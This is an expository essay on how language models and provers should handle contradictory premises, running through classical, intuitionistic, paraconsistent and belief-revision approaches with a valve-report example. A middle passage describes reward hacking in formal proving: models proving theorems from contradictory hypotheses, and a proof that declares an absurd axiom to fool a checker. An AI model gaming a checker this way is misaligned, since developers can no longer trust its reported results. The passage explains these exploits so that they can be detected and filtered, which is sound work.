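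Wiles's argument reasons towards a contradiction. It supposes that the equation has a solution, builds a curve from that solution, and shows that the curve would have impossible properties. The contradiction is harmless because Wiles has identified one assumption as the one to reject and has proved everything else. The author of the valve report asserts all four premises without identifying one to reject, and a model's success at proofs like Wiles's does not settle what it should do when such premises conflict.

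### Open and closed worlds

Suppose the report had contained only A, A→B and C, which are consistent. Under classical logic's open-world reading, D, the statement that the alarm is sounding, is "unknown" because the premises don't settle it. A closed-world reading treats any statement that can't be derived as false, so D would be false. Zheng and colleagues note that ProofWriter, an older dataset of rule-based problems, uses both schemes. The handwritten FOLIO dataset has an "unknown" label, whereas the earlier RuleTaker allows only true and false. A model's answer to the same problem could therefore be marked right under one scheme and wrong under the other.

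Whether to treat an unstated fact as false or unknown depends on the document. If a plant's alarm log records every active alarm, an alarm that isn't listed isn't sounding. A maintenance report isn't guaranteed to be complete, so a fault it doesn't mention may still exist.

Unlike classical logic, closed-world reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. Adding D to the report, for example, cancels ¬D. Closed-world reasoning can also create a contradiction. If a report states that either the gauge or the valve indicator has failed, and neither failure can be derived separately, a simple closed-world program treats both as false, which contradicts the report. It can also hide a contradiction, because the simplest closed-world rule languages store only positive facts and a translator cannot enter ¬B from the valve report. The program then derives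 B from the remaining premises and outputs that the tank is draining, with no sign of the conflicting report.

In Lean, failing to find a proof of a statement doesn't prove its negation, so Lean's results can disagree with closed-world labels. This matters if a developer uses Lean to reward answers on a dataset with those labels.

### Classes that may be empty

Even syllogisms, which are among the oldest reasoning tests, have two sets of right answers, depending on whether classes may be empty. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and each of these three statements takes one of four forms: all S are P, no S are P, some S are P, or some S are not P. The terms can be arranged in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible syllogisms. Of these, 24 are valid if every class mentioned has at least one member, an assumption called existential import, but only 15 are valid without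 it.

The other nine all draw a conclusion about "some" from two premises about "all" or "no", as in "all bikes are vehicles; all bikes have wheels; so some vehicles have wheels". This inference fails if there are no bikes. In first-order logic, "all bikes are vehicles" is usually translated as "for everything, if it is a bike, it is a vehicle", where "if" is the material conditional. The translated sentence is true when there are no bikes, so a standard prover will reject all nine unless the developer adds premises stating that the classes have members.

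Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, describe a system for a recent competition on syllogisms. Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument in a standard form, and a small program looks the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. This matched every validity label in the English test set. When the model judged the arguments directly, it matched 98.4%, and one of its errors was to accept this argument:

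- No bikes are cars.
- Every bike is a vehicle.
- So some vehicles are bikes.

The test marks the argument invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues attribute the model's answer to a bias towards plausible conclusions. They may be right, but if bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The table of 24 forms assumes that classes have members, so this item's label is inconsistent with the table. A model that consistently made the table's assumption would be marked wrong on this item even though it reasoned correctly.

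The convention also affects which texts count as contradictory. "All bikes are vehicles" and "no bikes are vehicles" are consistent if classes may be empty, and together they imply that there are no bikes. If every class must have a member, the two statements contradict each other, and any statement follows from them.

### Intuitionistic proof

Some mathematicians and computer scientists prefer intuitionistic logic, which has stricter requirements for proof than classical logic. Proving "P or Q" requires a proof of P or a proof of Q, so "P or not P" is not a general law.

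The choice between classical and intuitionistic logic can change a label. Suppose a manual states that the pump runs if the valve is open and that it also runs if the valve is not open. In classical logic, it follows that the pump runs, because the valve must be either open or not open. Intuitionistic logic doesn't allow that step unless the valve's state is established. It follows only that the pump's not running is impossible, which in this logic is a weaker claim than that the pump runs. A classical labeller would therefore mark "the pump runs" true, and an intuitionistic one would mark it unknown.

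Lean supports both constructive and classical proofs. Its core doesn't assume "P or not P", but Mathlib derives it from an axiom of choice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) lists that axiom as one of the three standard axioms. A proof that uses all three, as the Fermat proof does, counts as classical.

Switching to intuitionistic logic makes no difference when the premises are contradictory, because that logic keeps explosion. A and A→B give B, B and ¬B give an absurdity, and anything follows from an absurdity. Minimal logic, which is weaker still, drops that last rule, so D no longer follows from the valve report. But minimal logic defines ¬D as "D leads to an absurdity", which is true of every D when the premises already lead to one. It would still follow that the alarm is silent, the pump is off and the valve is shut.

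### Proofs from contradictory hypotheses

Someone could enter the valve report into Lean as a theorem with four hypotheses, A, A→B, ¬B and C, and the conclusion D. A one-line proof applies A→B to A to get B, which contradicts ¬B, and concludes D from the contradiction. Lean's kernel accepts this proof, and also accepts the same proof with ¬D as the conclusion. If a developer rewards a model for every accepted proof, either one earns full reward. Logicians call a theorem vacuous when it holds only because its hypotheses can't all be true.

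Vacuous theorems get into training data mainly through translation. Far more mathematical problems are written in ordinary language than in Lean, so developers use language models to translate them into Lean, and some translations have contradictory hypotheses. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a training set built this way. The translated problem assumed that z² = −1, z³ = −1 and z⁶ = 1 for every complex number z and that the tangent of an angle was 2√3, and asked for a proof that the angle was 5π/3. Putting z = 1 into the first hypothesis gives 1 = −1, so the theorem is provable even though its conclusion is wrong (the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3).

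The filter, called hypothesis rejection, replaces the conclusion with "False", a statement that is never true, and asks the model to prove it. If the model succeeds, the hypotheses are contradictory and the filter drops the statement. This filter and a separate quality score left 712,073 statements from an initial 869,659 problems.

The filter catches only the contradictions that the model can find. Failing to prove "False" doesn't show that the hypotheses are consistent, and a model that improves during training may later find a contradiction it missed when the filter ran. The next stage of the pipeline made missed contradictions more serious. To save time, Xin and colleagues searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel and stopped when either search succeeded, reasoning that the other could no longer succeed. That holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. If they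 are contradictory, the statement and its negation are both provable, and whichever proof was found first went into the training data.

Benchmarks have the same fault. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem from CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, about an infinite word that repeats with period N. The problem requires N to be the smallest period, and an early Lean translation expressed this as "no number below N is a period". But shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so zero counts as a period in Lean, and the hypotheses contradict each other. A model found the contradiction and used it to prove the theorem without doing any combinatorics. CombiBench's makers have since corrected the statement, which only needed to exclude zero.

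The same researchers ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks and their variants, about 10,000 problems with copies counted separately, and found 398 defects that a program could prove, including false theorems, added axioms and contradictory hypotheses. They check for vacuity by trying to refute the hypotheses with Lean's simpler automatic methods, which can catch "x < 0 and x > 0" but are unlikely to find deeper contradictions. Language models did worse at finding this kind of error by reading the statements. Of six categories of error, the one that included contradictory premises was the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second hardest for GPT-5.2. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are real, were 0.18 and 0.15 out of 1.

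*Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) introduces the newest check, which examines the proof by replacing the goal of a finished proof with a meaningless placeholder and seeing whether Lean still accepts it. If Lean does, the proof never used the goal and most likely derived a contradiction from the hypotheses. The one-line proof of D from the valve report would fail this test. A genuine proof by contradiction passes because it assumes the negation of the goal and has to use that assumption.

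The case that prompted the check would have been hard to find by reading. A reference work lists the zeros of the Fresnel integral in order of absolute value. The Lean version listed all the zeros in one quarter of the plane in order of their real parts. No such list exists, because the real parts get arbitrarily close to zero and no zero has the smallest one. Language-model judges rated the translation faithful, every other method in the comparison accepted it, and Lean accepted a proof.

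The check needs a finished proof, so it can't screen unsolved problems. Eight of the 12 alarms it raised on 617 statements from research projects were false. It can also miss a vacuous theorem if the proof reaches the conclusion by relevant steps without using the contradiction. Testing the hypotheses before training and the proof afterwards therefore catches more than either test alone. Mei and Douglas combine their check with numerical tests and language-model judges. On their own collection of statements, 4.8% of the statements the combination accepted were wrong, compared with 15.7% for GPT-5.5 judging alone, but the combination also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements.

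A model can also supply the contradiction itself. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) lists ways to cheat a checker, including a proof that declares an absurd axiom and derives the target from it. This cheat is easier to stop than a bad translation, because a reward program can reject any proof that uses axioms outside an approved list.

A developer should filter out theorems with contradictory hypotheses only from the goals that earn reward. Such theorems are useful steps in proofs by contradiction, which often need lemmas about things that turn out not to exist, such as the curve built from a solution to Fermat's equation.

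For a mathematical problem, contradictory hypotheses usually mean that somebody made a translation mistake, and discarding the item does little harm. An operator can't discard the valve report, because it accurately records the instrument readings and somebody has to decide whether to send an engineer. Classical logic can detect the conflict and identify the three premises involved. A further rule, such as Islam and colleagues' choice of "Indeterminate" as the correct label, has to determine what the model should then answer about the valve, the tank, the pump and the alarm.

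## Reasoning on while a contradiction is contained

A paraconsistent logic rejects explosion, so only a limited set of conclusions follows from the valve report, and nobody has to decide which premise is wrong. It also protects against conflicts that nobody has noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on paraconsistent logic notes that a database may still contain contradictions after people have tried to clean it, and that a classical program could then return spurious answers.

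### Four values for a question-answering computer

In the 1970s the American logician Nuel Belnap asked how a computer should answer questions from a database that might contain contradictions and gaps. He drew on work by J. Michael Dunn, and logicians now call the result Belnap-Dunn logic, or first-degree entailment. As *On Universally Free First-Order Extensions of Belnap-Dunn's Four-Valued Logic* (2024) explains, the computer keeps track of two things about each statement: whether anyone has told it that the statement is true, and whether anyone has told it that the statement is false. This gives four possible values:

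- True: the computer has information only that the statement is true.
- False: it has information only that the statement is false.
- Both: it has information each way.
- Neither: it has no information.

The values describe the computer's information. If A has the value "both", the computer has received conflicting information about a valve that is in fact either open or shut.

"Not" swaps true and false and leaves the other two values unchanged. "P and Q" is told true if both parts are told true, and told false if at least one part is told false. "P or Q" is told true if at least one part is told true, and told false only if both parts are told false. These rules produce the following tables.

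| P and Q | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | both | neither | false |
| **both** | both | both | false | false |
| **neither** | neither | false | neither | false |
| **false** | false | false | false | false |

| P or Q | true | both | neither | false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **true** | true | true | true | true |
| **both** | true | both | true | both |
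| **neither** | true | true | neither | neither |
| **false** | true | both | neither | false |

The odd entry is that "both" and "neither" combine to give false. The computer has information against the "both" part, which counts against the whole, and no information for the "neither" part, so nothing supports the whole. *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) uses the same table and checks its algebra in Lean, which illustrates that a paraconsistent logic can be studied with ordinary mathematics.

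A valuation assigns one of the values to each basic statement. A statement is "at least true" if its value is "true" or "both". A conclusion follows from some premises if it is at least true in every valuation that makes all the premises at least true. Classical logic uses the same definition with only two values.

Blasio (2022), in *Revisiting the Dunn-Belnap logic*, objects that this definition uses only information that statements are true, although information that they are false is just as important for the computer. A conclusion can follow even when the computer also has evidence against it. A developer can partly address this by testing every statement and its negation and reporting both results.

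Graham Priest's logic LP, published in 1979, is Belnap-Dunn logic without the value "neither". In LP, "D or not D" is therefore always at least true, whereas in Belnap-Dunn logic it can be "neither". LP has the same logical truths as classical logic but fewer valid inferences. The two paraconsistent logics give the same answer to every question the operator asked.

### What follows from the valve report

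Suppose A→B means "not A, or B", as in classical logic. A, ¬B and C follow from the report because they are premises. To see what else follows, look for the valuations that make all the premises at least true. A must be true or both, and B must be false or both. The rule also has to be at least true, which requires either A or B to have the value "both". That leaves three combinations:

| A | B | ¬A | ¬B | A→B |
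|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | false | both | true | both |
| true | both | false | both | both |
| both | both | both | both | both |

B does not follow from the premises, because in the top row every premise is at least true and B is false. The middle row shows the same for ¬A. ¬C does not follow because C can be set to true, and neither D nor ¬D follows because D can take any value. In LP, 18 of the 81 possible valuations make all the premises at least true, compared with none in classical logic.

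C. I. Lewis's derivation of the alarm now fails at its second line, because ¬A doesn't follow. Adding ¬A as a premise wouldn't fix the derivation, because if A is "both" and D is false, then "A or D" and ¬A are at least true but D is not.

It also follows that the information about the valve or the information about the tank is contradictory. The logic therefore identifies where the conflict is without favoring one instrument over another, and it does not implicate the pump.

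The labels are less impressive. By a classical labeller's definitions of "true", "false" and "unknown", A is true, B is false, C is true and D is unknown. A model could get all four right by looking up each statement in the report and ignoring the rule about draining. The labels don't show the conflict, because in this reading it falls on the rule. A→B means "not A, or B", and A and ¬B together are its negation, so A→B has the value "both" in every row of the table. A developer who chose LP for its neutrality might not expect the conflict to fall on the rule.

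A classical solver can compute these results. The program first rewrites the premises so that "not" applies only to single letters. It then replaces each basic statement with two independent letters, such as A⁺ for "told true" and A⁻ for "told false". The report becomes A⁺, "A⁻ or B⁺", B⁻ and C⁺. These formulas are classically consistent because A⁺ and A⁻ don't exclude each other. B doesn't follow from the report because the new formulas don't entail B⁺. For LP, the program also adds "A⁺ or A⁻" and the matching formula for every other basic statement.

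### A conditional that supports modus ponens

When "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", LP doesn't allow the step from "the valve is open" and "if the valve is open, the tank is draining" to "the tank is draining". Most readers would expect a model to draw that conclusion, so LP needs a different "if".

One simple definition gives A→B the same value as B when A is at least true, and makes A→B true otherwise. Modus ponens is then valid, because B is at least true whenever A and A→B are. B now follows from the valve report, and so does ¬B, which is a premise, so B's value must be "both". D and ¬A still don't follow, because the premises are all at least true when A and C are true, B is "both" and D is false.

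The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes stronger conditionals from relevant logics, which require a connection between the premises and the conclusion of a valid argument. Many also support modus tollens, the inference from A→B and ¬B to ¬A. Using one that does leads to contradictions about both the valve and the tank, which is perhaps closest to what a careful operator would think.

| Statement | Classical logic | LP, "not A, or B" | "If" with modus ponens | "If" with modus tollens too |
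|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (valve open) | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| ¬A | follows | no | no | follows |
| B (tank draining) | follows | no | follows | follows |
| ¬B | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| C (pump on) | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| ¬C, D, ¬D | all follow | none | none | none |

The three paraconsistent columns differ on the valve and the tank, so a labeller can't follow the instruction "use a paraconsistent logic" unless the developer also chooses a conditional.

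Even without explosion, modus ponens spreads the effects of the contradiction along every rule that starts from B. Suppose the manual adds that if the tank drains, the sump fills. The program derives that the tank is draining, then that the sump is filling. It labels the second conclusion "true" because nothing in the report states that the sump isn't filling, even though the conclusion rests on a claim that the gauge contradicts. To prevent this, a program has to record which premises each conclusion depends on and mark the conclusions that depend on a contradictory one.

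### The loss of disjunctive syllogism, and ways to get it back

Changing the conditional restores modus ponens but not disjunctive syllogism. Suppose an engineer establishes that a fault is in the valve or the pump, and then rules out the pump. In LP it doesn't follow that the fault is in the valve, because "the fault is in the pump" might have the value "both". The two premises would then be at least true even if "the fault is in the valve" were false.

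This loss is serious because people diagnose faults, solve puzzles and debug programs by elimination, usually with no reason to suspect that their information is contradictory. It also affects software, since many theorem provers rely on resolution, which derives "Q or R" from "P or Q" and "not P, or R". Disjunctive syllogism is a special case of resolution, so resolution fails in LP too, unless the program uses separate letters for "told true" and "told false".

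Paraconsistent logicians reply that elimination is unsafe only where the information conflicts. If one test ruled out the pump and another found a fault in it, the engineer shouldn't conclude anything about the valve. The Internet Encyclopedia compares classical logic to Newtonian physics, which is accurate in its ordinary range. The difficulty is specifying that range in a way a program can apply.

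Priest (1991), in *Minimally inconsistent LP*, treats consistency as a default. His logic ignores any valuation that contains more contradiction than the premises require. It discards a valuation if another one also gives every premise the value "true" or "both", but assigns "both" to only some, or none, of the basic statements that have that value in the first.

For the valve report, this eliminates the combination in which A and B each have the value "both", and it makes C simply true. A, ¬B and C still follow, while B and ¬A still don't. If the report adds "the pump is off, or the breaker is closed", it doesn't follow in LP that the breaker is closed, because C might have the value "both". It does follow in the default version, because nothing in the report indicates a conflict about the pump. When the premises are consistent, the default version gives the same conclusions as classical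 logic. Priest also shows that it yields every statement only if LP does.

The result is non-monotonic. If a second sensor indicates that the pump is off, the conclusion about the breaker disappears.

Reasoning in stages can also go wrong. "C and not C" entails "C and not C, or D". Taken alone, this second statement is consistent, so under the default version we assume that there is no contradiction and conclude D. Yet D doesn't follow from "C and not C" itself. A program that replaced its premises with an intermediate conclusion could therefore bring explosion back. A language model that summarises a long document and then reasons from the summary does something similar, so the summary needs to record any conflicts.

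Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and colleagues in Ghent developed, apply the same default to the steps of a proof. They have a base logic whose rules always hold, a list of abnormalities (usually contradictions), and a strategy for withdrawing steps when an abnormality appears. Suppose the report also states that the tank is draining or the alarm is sounding. Following the pattern of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a proof might go like this:

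1. From ¬B and "B or D", infer D, on condition that the information about B isn't contradictory.
2. From A and "not A, or B", infer B, on condition that the information about A isn't contradictory.
3. B contradicts ¬B, so withdraw D.

Under the usual strategies, B is withdrawn too, because the premises establish only that the information about A or the information about B is contradictory. The program withdrew D because further reasoning revealed more about the premises it already had, with no premise added between the first step and the third. This is realistic, since a person working through a long file does the same, but it is awkward for a developer who scores each step of a model's reasoning as the model writes it, because D was a reasonable inference at the time.

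Newton da Costa and other logicians in Brazil developed a more explicit approach, the logics of formal inconsistency, which include a symbol that marks a statement as consistent. Classical reasoning applies to marked statements. An operator who trusts the pump sensor can mark C as consistent and then conclude that the breaker is closed. If a second sensor contradicts C, the contradiction causes explosion, so a wrong mark is dangerous. The advantage is that somebody can check the assumption of consistency, because it appears in the premises.

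### Conflicting inputs and true contradictions

Priest also defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. The usual candidate is the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which seems to be true if and only if it is not true. Critics sometimes reject paraconsistent logic because they find dialetheism unbelievable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes paraconsistency, which is a property of a consequence relation, from dialetheism, which is a claim about truth. The Internet Encyclopedia describes a range of views. At the modest end, contradictions always come from human error, and a paraconsistent logic limits the damage. A developer needs only this modest view to use any of the logics above, including LP, for documents that conflict. For example, if two people disagree about whether a valve is open, Belnap's computer can store both reports without anyone having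 to believe that the valve is both open and shut.

The modest view changes the meaning of "A follows" to "the report supports A". This is weaker than saying that A is true if the report is accurate, since the report can't be entirely accurate. An operator deciding whether to send an engineer still needs to know how reliable the instruments are. A careless translation of the value "both" could also turn a correct answer, "the report contains conflicting information about the tank", into a false one, "the tank is both draining and not draining".

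### Splitting the information into fragments

The philosopher David Lewis (not the C. I. Lewis of the explosion argument) proposed keeping classical logic and applying it to one consistent part of the information at a time. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) he gives an example from his life in Princeton. He used to believe that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Although these beliefs were inconsistent, he didn't believe every statement, and he never believed the conjunction of the three. Different fragments of his beliefs guided him on different occasions, and he changed his mind when he put them together.

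The valve report has the same structure. A developer could divide it by instrument, with the manual's rule and the pump reading in both fragments:

- The valve indicator's fragment contains A, A→B and C, so B follows.
- The level gauge's fragment contains ¬B, A→B and C, so ¬A follows.

If a conclusion counts when at least one fragment supports it, then A, ¬A, B, ¬B and C all count and D doesn't. If a conclusion must hold in every fragment, C counts, but A and B don't. Modus ponens and disjunctive syllogism both work within a fragment. But the step from two supported statements to their conjunction can fail. For example, B and ¬B each have support, but no fragment supports "B and ¬B". In LP, by contrast, that step is always valid but disjunctive syllogism isn't.

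Lewis also suggests in *Truth in Fiction* that the method can be applied to a story that contradicts itself by extracting consistent fragments from it. Stanisław Jaśkowski proposed a related rule for discussions in 1948, under which a statement holds if some participant's position supports it.

The main weakness is that results depend on how somebody divides the information. Using the largest consistent parts (maximal consistent subsets) avoids an arbitrary choice, but it also allows a part that contains A and ¬B and omits the manual's rule. Punctuation can matter too. If an inspector writes "the valve is open but the tank isn't draining" as one sentence, and the program treats sentences as units, A and ¬B can't go into different fragments. Jaśkowski's logic has a similar limitation, because a single participant who asserts "A and not A" still causes explosion.

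The method suits conflicts between sources better than conflicts within a single source. If two maintenance logs disagree, a model can work out what follows from each log and say in its answer which log it used. Each piece of reasoning is ordinary deduction that a classical prover can check.

Fragmentation is also a theory of belief. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) uses it to explain how people can have information available for one purpose but not for another. He lists unsolved problems in constructing such models and in judging whether a fragmented believer is rational. The same problems would arise for a language model that gives incompatible answers to the same question worded differently. Calling its beliefs fragmented describes this behaviour but doesn't settle whether the developer should correct it.

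### A paraconsistent reasoner around a language model

In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) built a version of Belnap's computer that uses a language model as a source of facts. The paper extends their 2025 conference paper. A symbolic program does the reasoning. To check whether a basic statement is true, it sends the model two separate requests. One is to verify the statement and finish with "verified" or "cannot verify". The other is to refute it and finish with "refuted" or "cannot refute". The program makes each request three times and takes the majority answer.

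The two results together give one of Belnap's four values. In Allen and colleagues' example, the model couldn't verify that America was discovered in 1492, because people had reached the Americas long before. It couldn't refute the statement either, because it is accurate about European exploration, so the value was "neither". Each request also has a third possible result for malformed replies and timeouts, but none occurred in the main experiment.

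The researchers tested this method on its own with 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions on general topics. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The test used three larger models (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller ones (Llama 4 Scout, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku). If a model verified an answer without refuting it, or refuted it without verifying it, the program accepted that judgement. Otherwise it abstained. For comparison, each model also judged every answer with a single true-or-false question. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for true and false answers.

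| Test and models | F1 with two requests | Share judged | F1 with one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, larger models | 0.699 | 58.9% | 0.633 |
| GPQA, smaller models | 0.608 | 50.4% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA, larger models | 0.736 | 58.4% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA, smaller models | 0.624 | 49.9% | 0.570 |

Two requests raised F1 by about 0.06 on average, but the program abstained on nearly half the items. It also used about twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and took 2.6 to 3 times as long.

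The comparison favours the method because the program's score covers only the items it judged, while the single question's score covers all of them. On these balanced sets, F1 is roughly the share of correct judgements. Out of 100 GPQA items, the larger models would then get about 41 right and 18 wrong with two requests and leave 41 unjudged. With one question, they would get about 63 right and 37 wrong. Whether two requests are better depends on how harmful a mistake is. Allen and colleagues give medical diagnosis as a case where abstaining is better, which seems right. But a fair test would let the single-question method abstain equally often, for example when repeated samples disagree, and they don't report one.

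The models gave contradictory results more often than they gave none. The larger models both verified and refuted about 30% of the answers and did neither for about 11%. Allen and colleagues attribute the contradictory results to real conflicts in what the models have learned, which no rewording of the statement could resolve. Judging from their data, though, the instructions probably caused many of them. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 8.2% of GPQA answers when given a short, direct request, and on 50.2% when given a longer one that asked for step-by-step analysis. The longer refutation request tells the model to build a case that the answer is wrong, and a model that can argue either side will often succeed. Llama 4 Maverick had the best GPQA result. With the direct request, it scored 0.774 while judging 85.2% of the items, compared with 0.722 for the single question.

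All six models are long out of date, so the exact rates matter less than their sensitivity to wording. A developer who uses the method should measure how much the share of contradictory results changes with the wording before treating a contradiction as evidence about the model's knowledge.

The full system combines these judgements with rules. It uses Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is related to Belnap-Dunn logic but stricter. In Angell's logic, A doesn't entail "A or D", because D may introduce a subject that A doesn't cover. The program applies the rules to known facts, derives new ones and queries the model about each. If the model's answer refutes a derived statement, the program records the refutation beside the statement and continues. Refutations have separate symbols, much like the paired letters described above.

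Allen and colleagues demonstrated this with 228 statements about medicines, including some deliberately false rules, such as the rule that benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives that includes Valium) are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements. GPT-4o's judgements conflicted with the stored or derived statements in 92 cases, including all 25 derived statements that an opioid was not addictive. The run took under 13 minutes. Applying the rules took 0.006 seconds, and nearly all the remaining time was spent on 4,272 requests to GPT-4o and a final check of the combined statements.

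The demonstration shows that the program can keep working with 92 contradictions and list them for a pharmacist to review. It doesn't show how well the system would find errors in a real database, because the researchers planted these errors and chose well-known facts. They leave a full error analysis and a comparison with a classical reasoner to later work.

The title's "sound and complete" refers to the logic. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is valid, and complete if it can prove everything valid. Allen and colleagues show that the logic keeps both properties when a language model assigns the values. The proof works because the logic already allows for any values the model could assign, provided that each value stays fixed during the reasoning. The program keeps the values fixed by storing each one the first time and reusing it afterward.

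Neither property requires the model's judgements to be correct. A model that answered at random would satisfy both theorems as long as the program stored its answers. If the model wrongly verifies that a drug is safe and fails to refute it, the program will draw valid inferences from that mistake. Storing the answers can also hide instability, since a model that would change its judgement if asked again appears consistent. The theorems also assume that the model interprets each statement according to its meaning in the logic, even though the program sends it raw formulas such as "Nonaddictive(valium)".

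The system would add little to the valve report. It would use the rule and the valve reading to derive that the tank is draining, and would record the conflict with the gauge. But the model has no information about this plant, so it could neither verify nor refute that the valve is open. Allen and colleagues expect the same result for any private identifier, and suggest retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the request. Those documents could also conflict.

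This work puts a reasoner around a language model and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it provides no evidence about whether a model can learn to contain contradictions in its own reasoning. No published study appears to have trained a language model on labels from a paraconsistent logic. A solver can produce such labels by testing whether each statement and its negation follow from the premises, then assigning "true", "false", "conflicting" or "unknown". Nobody has measured whether a model trained on these labels would handle new conflicts sensibly or would start reporting conflicts in documents that have none.

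## Removing a contradiction by ranking sources or revising beliefs

A paraconsistent logic leaves the operator with conflicting information about the valve. Other methods leave out part of the report to make it consistent, then apply classical logic to the rest. The main difficulty is choosing what to leave out.

### Maximal consistent subsets

A maximal consistent subset is a consistent part of the premises that would become inconsistent if it gained any other premise. The valve report has three:

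| Premise left out | Premises kept | Valve | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬B | A, A→B, C | open | draining |
| A→B | A, ¬B, C | open | not draining |
| A | A→B, ¬B, C | shut | not draining |

*On inference from inconsistent premisses* (Rescher and Manor, 1970) uses these subsets to define two kinds of consequence. A weak consequence follows from at least one subset, and an inevitable consequence follows from all of them. C is an inevitable consequence, A and B are only weak consequences, and D is neither, which matches the result from David Lewis's fragments.

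Rescher and Manor find the weak consequences too broad, because they can contradict each other, and the inevitable ones too narrow. An operator who accepts only inevitable consequences learns that the pump is on but very little about the valve, only that it is open or the tank is not draining, which holds in every row of the table. Even this cautious option assumes that the indicator and the gauge are not both wrong, because each subset leaves out only one premise. A power surge could damage both.

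Logicians have defined several relations between these two extremes. Batens (2003), in *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations*, discusses five relations based on the same subsets. One, argued consequence, accepts a statement if some subset entails it and no subset entails its negation. It never yields both a statement and its negation, but its conclusions can still conflict as a group. "A or D" and "¬A or D" are both argued consequences of the valve report, and together they entail D, that the alarm is sounding. A program therefore can't safely reuse these conclusions as premises, which is also true of Priest's default version of LP.

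The number of subsets can also grow quickly. Ten unrelated pairs of contradictory readings produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, maximal consistent subsets.

### Ranking the premises

Rescher and Manor's own compromise is to use only the subsets that some criterion prefers. Roos (2024), in *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge*, a reworded version of a 1992 paper, describes how to do this when the criterion is reliability:

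1. Sort the premises from most to least reliable, and start an empty list.
2. Take each premise in turn. Add it if it is consistent with the list, and skip it otherwise.
3. Draw classical conclusions from the finished list.

Suppose the operator trusts the tank gauge and the manual's rule more than the valve indicator. The program adds ¬B and A→B, skips A, and adds C wherever it ranks. The resulting list entails ¬A, so the program concludes that the valve is shut. Roos works through an example of the same form, except that the premise in the position of ¬B is the least reliable. There the program drops ¬B and concludes B. The answers are reversed only because the ranking differs, since the premises and the logic are the same in both cases.

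People often know only part of the ranking. Roos's method then tries every complete order that fits what they know and keeps the conclusions that all the orders share. Suppose the operator knows that the gauge is more reliable than the valve indicator but can't judge the manual's rule. If the rule ranks last, the program drops it and concludes that the valve is open. Otherwise, the program drops A and concludes that the valve is shut. The tank isn't draining in either case, so the method keeps that conclusion. It reaches no conclusion about the valve, because that also depends on how far to trust the manual.

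A program that handles conflicts as it finds them may also have to restore a premise it has dropped. Suppose, ignoring the tank, that an inspector notes that the valve is shut and the pump is off. The note is more reliable than the valve indicator but less reliable than the pump sensor. The program first drops A, the valve indicator's reading, because the note contradicts it. It then drops the note because the pump sensor contradicts it, which leaves no reason to reject A. Roos's program therefore records which premises each conclusion depends on and which premises count against each premise it drops. This is another reason for a model to include rejected claims when it summarizes several documents.

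### Revising beliefs when new information arrives

The best-known theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and people call it AGM after their initials. It describes a reasoner with consistent beliefs who receives a new statement. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, expansion adds a statement, contraction removes one, and revision adds a statement while removing whatever would make the result inconsistent. In plain words, the six basic postulates for revision are:

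- The result contains everything that follows from it.
- The result contains the new statement.
- The result contains nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and the new statement together.
- If the new statement is compatible with the old beliefs, the reasoner removes nothing.
- The result is consistent, unless the new statement contradicts itself.
- Logically equivalent statements lead to the same result.

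Suppose the operator believes A, A→B and C, and therefore B, and then reads the gauge, which shows ¬B. The postulates require the operator to accept ¬B and give up A or the rule A→B, but they don't determine which. They also don't protect the belief that the pump is on. An operator who responded to any contradiction by discarding every old belief would satisfy all six postulates. Logicians have since proposed extra postulates to protect beliefs unrelated to the contradiction.

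Gärdenfors used an ordering called epistemic entrenchment to decide which beliefs to give up. Beliefs that are more useful in inquiry are more entrenched, and the reasoner gives up the least entrenched first. To remove B, the operator keeps another belief Q exactly when "B or Q" is more entrenched than B. When Q is the manual's rule, "B or Q" is equivalent to the rule itself, so the operator keeps the rule if it is more entrenched than B. The postulates for entrenchment then ensure that the operator also removes A.

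Gärdenfors thought that laws of nature should generally outrank single facts because they explain more. A rule in a plant manual is not a law of nature, so his argument may not justify ranking the rule above the valve indicator.

AGM applies to sets of beliefs that contain everything that logically follows from them. Many later theories instead use a finite list, called a belief base, and treat all other beliefs as derived from it. The Encyclopedia illustrates the difference with two people, Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's list contains these as two separate beliefs. Bob's list contains the first belief and the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. The same beliefs follow from both lists, but when Abe and Bob learn that the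 party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

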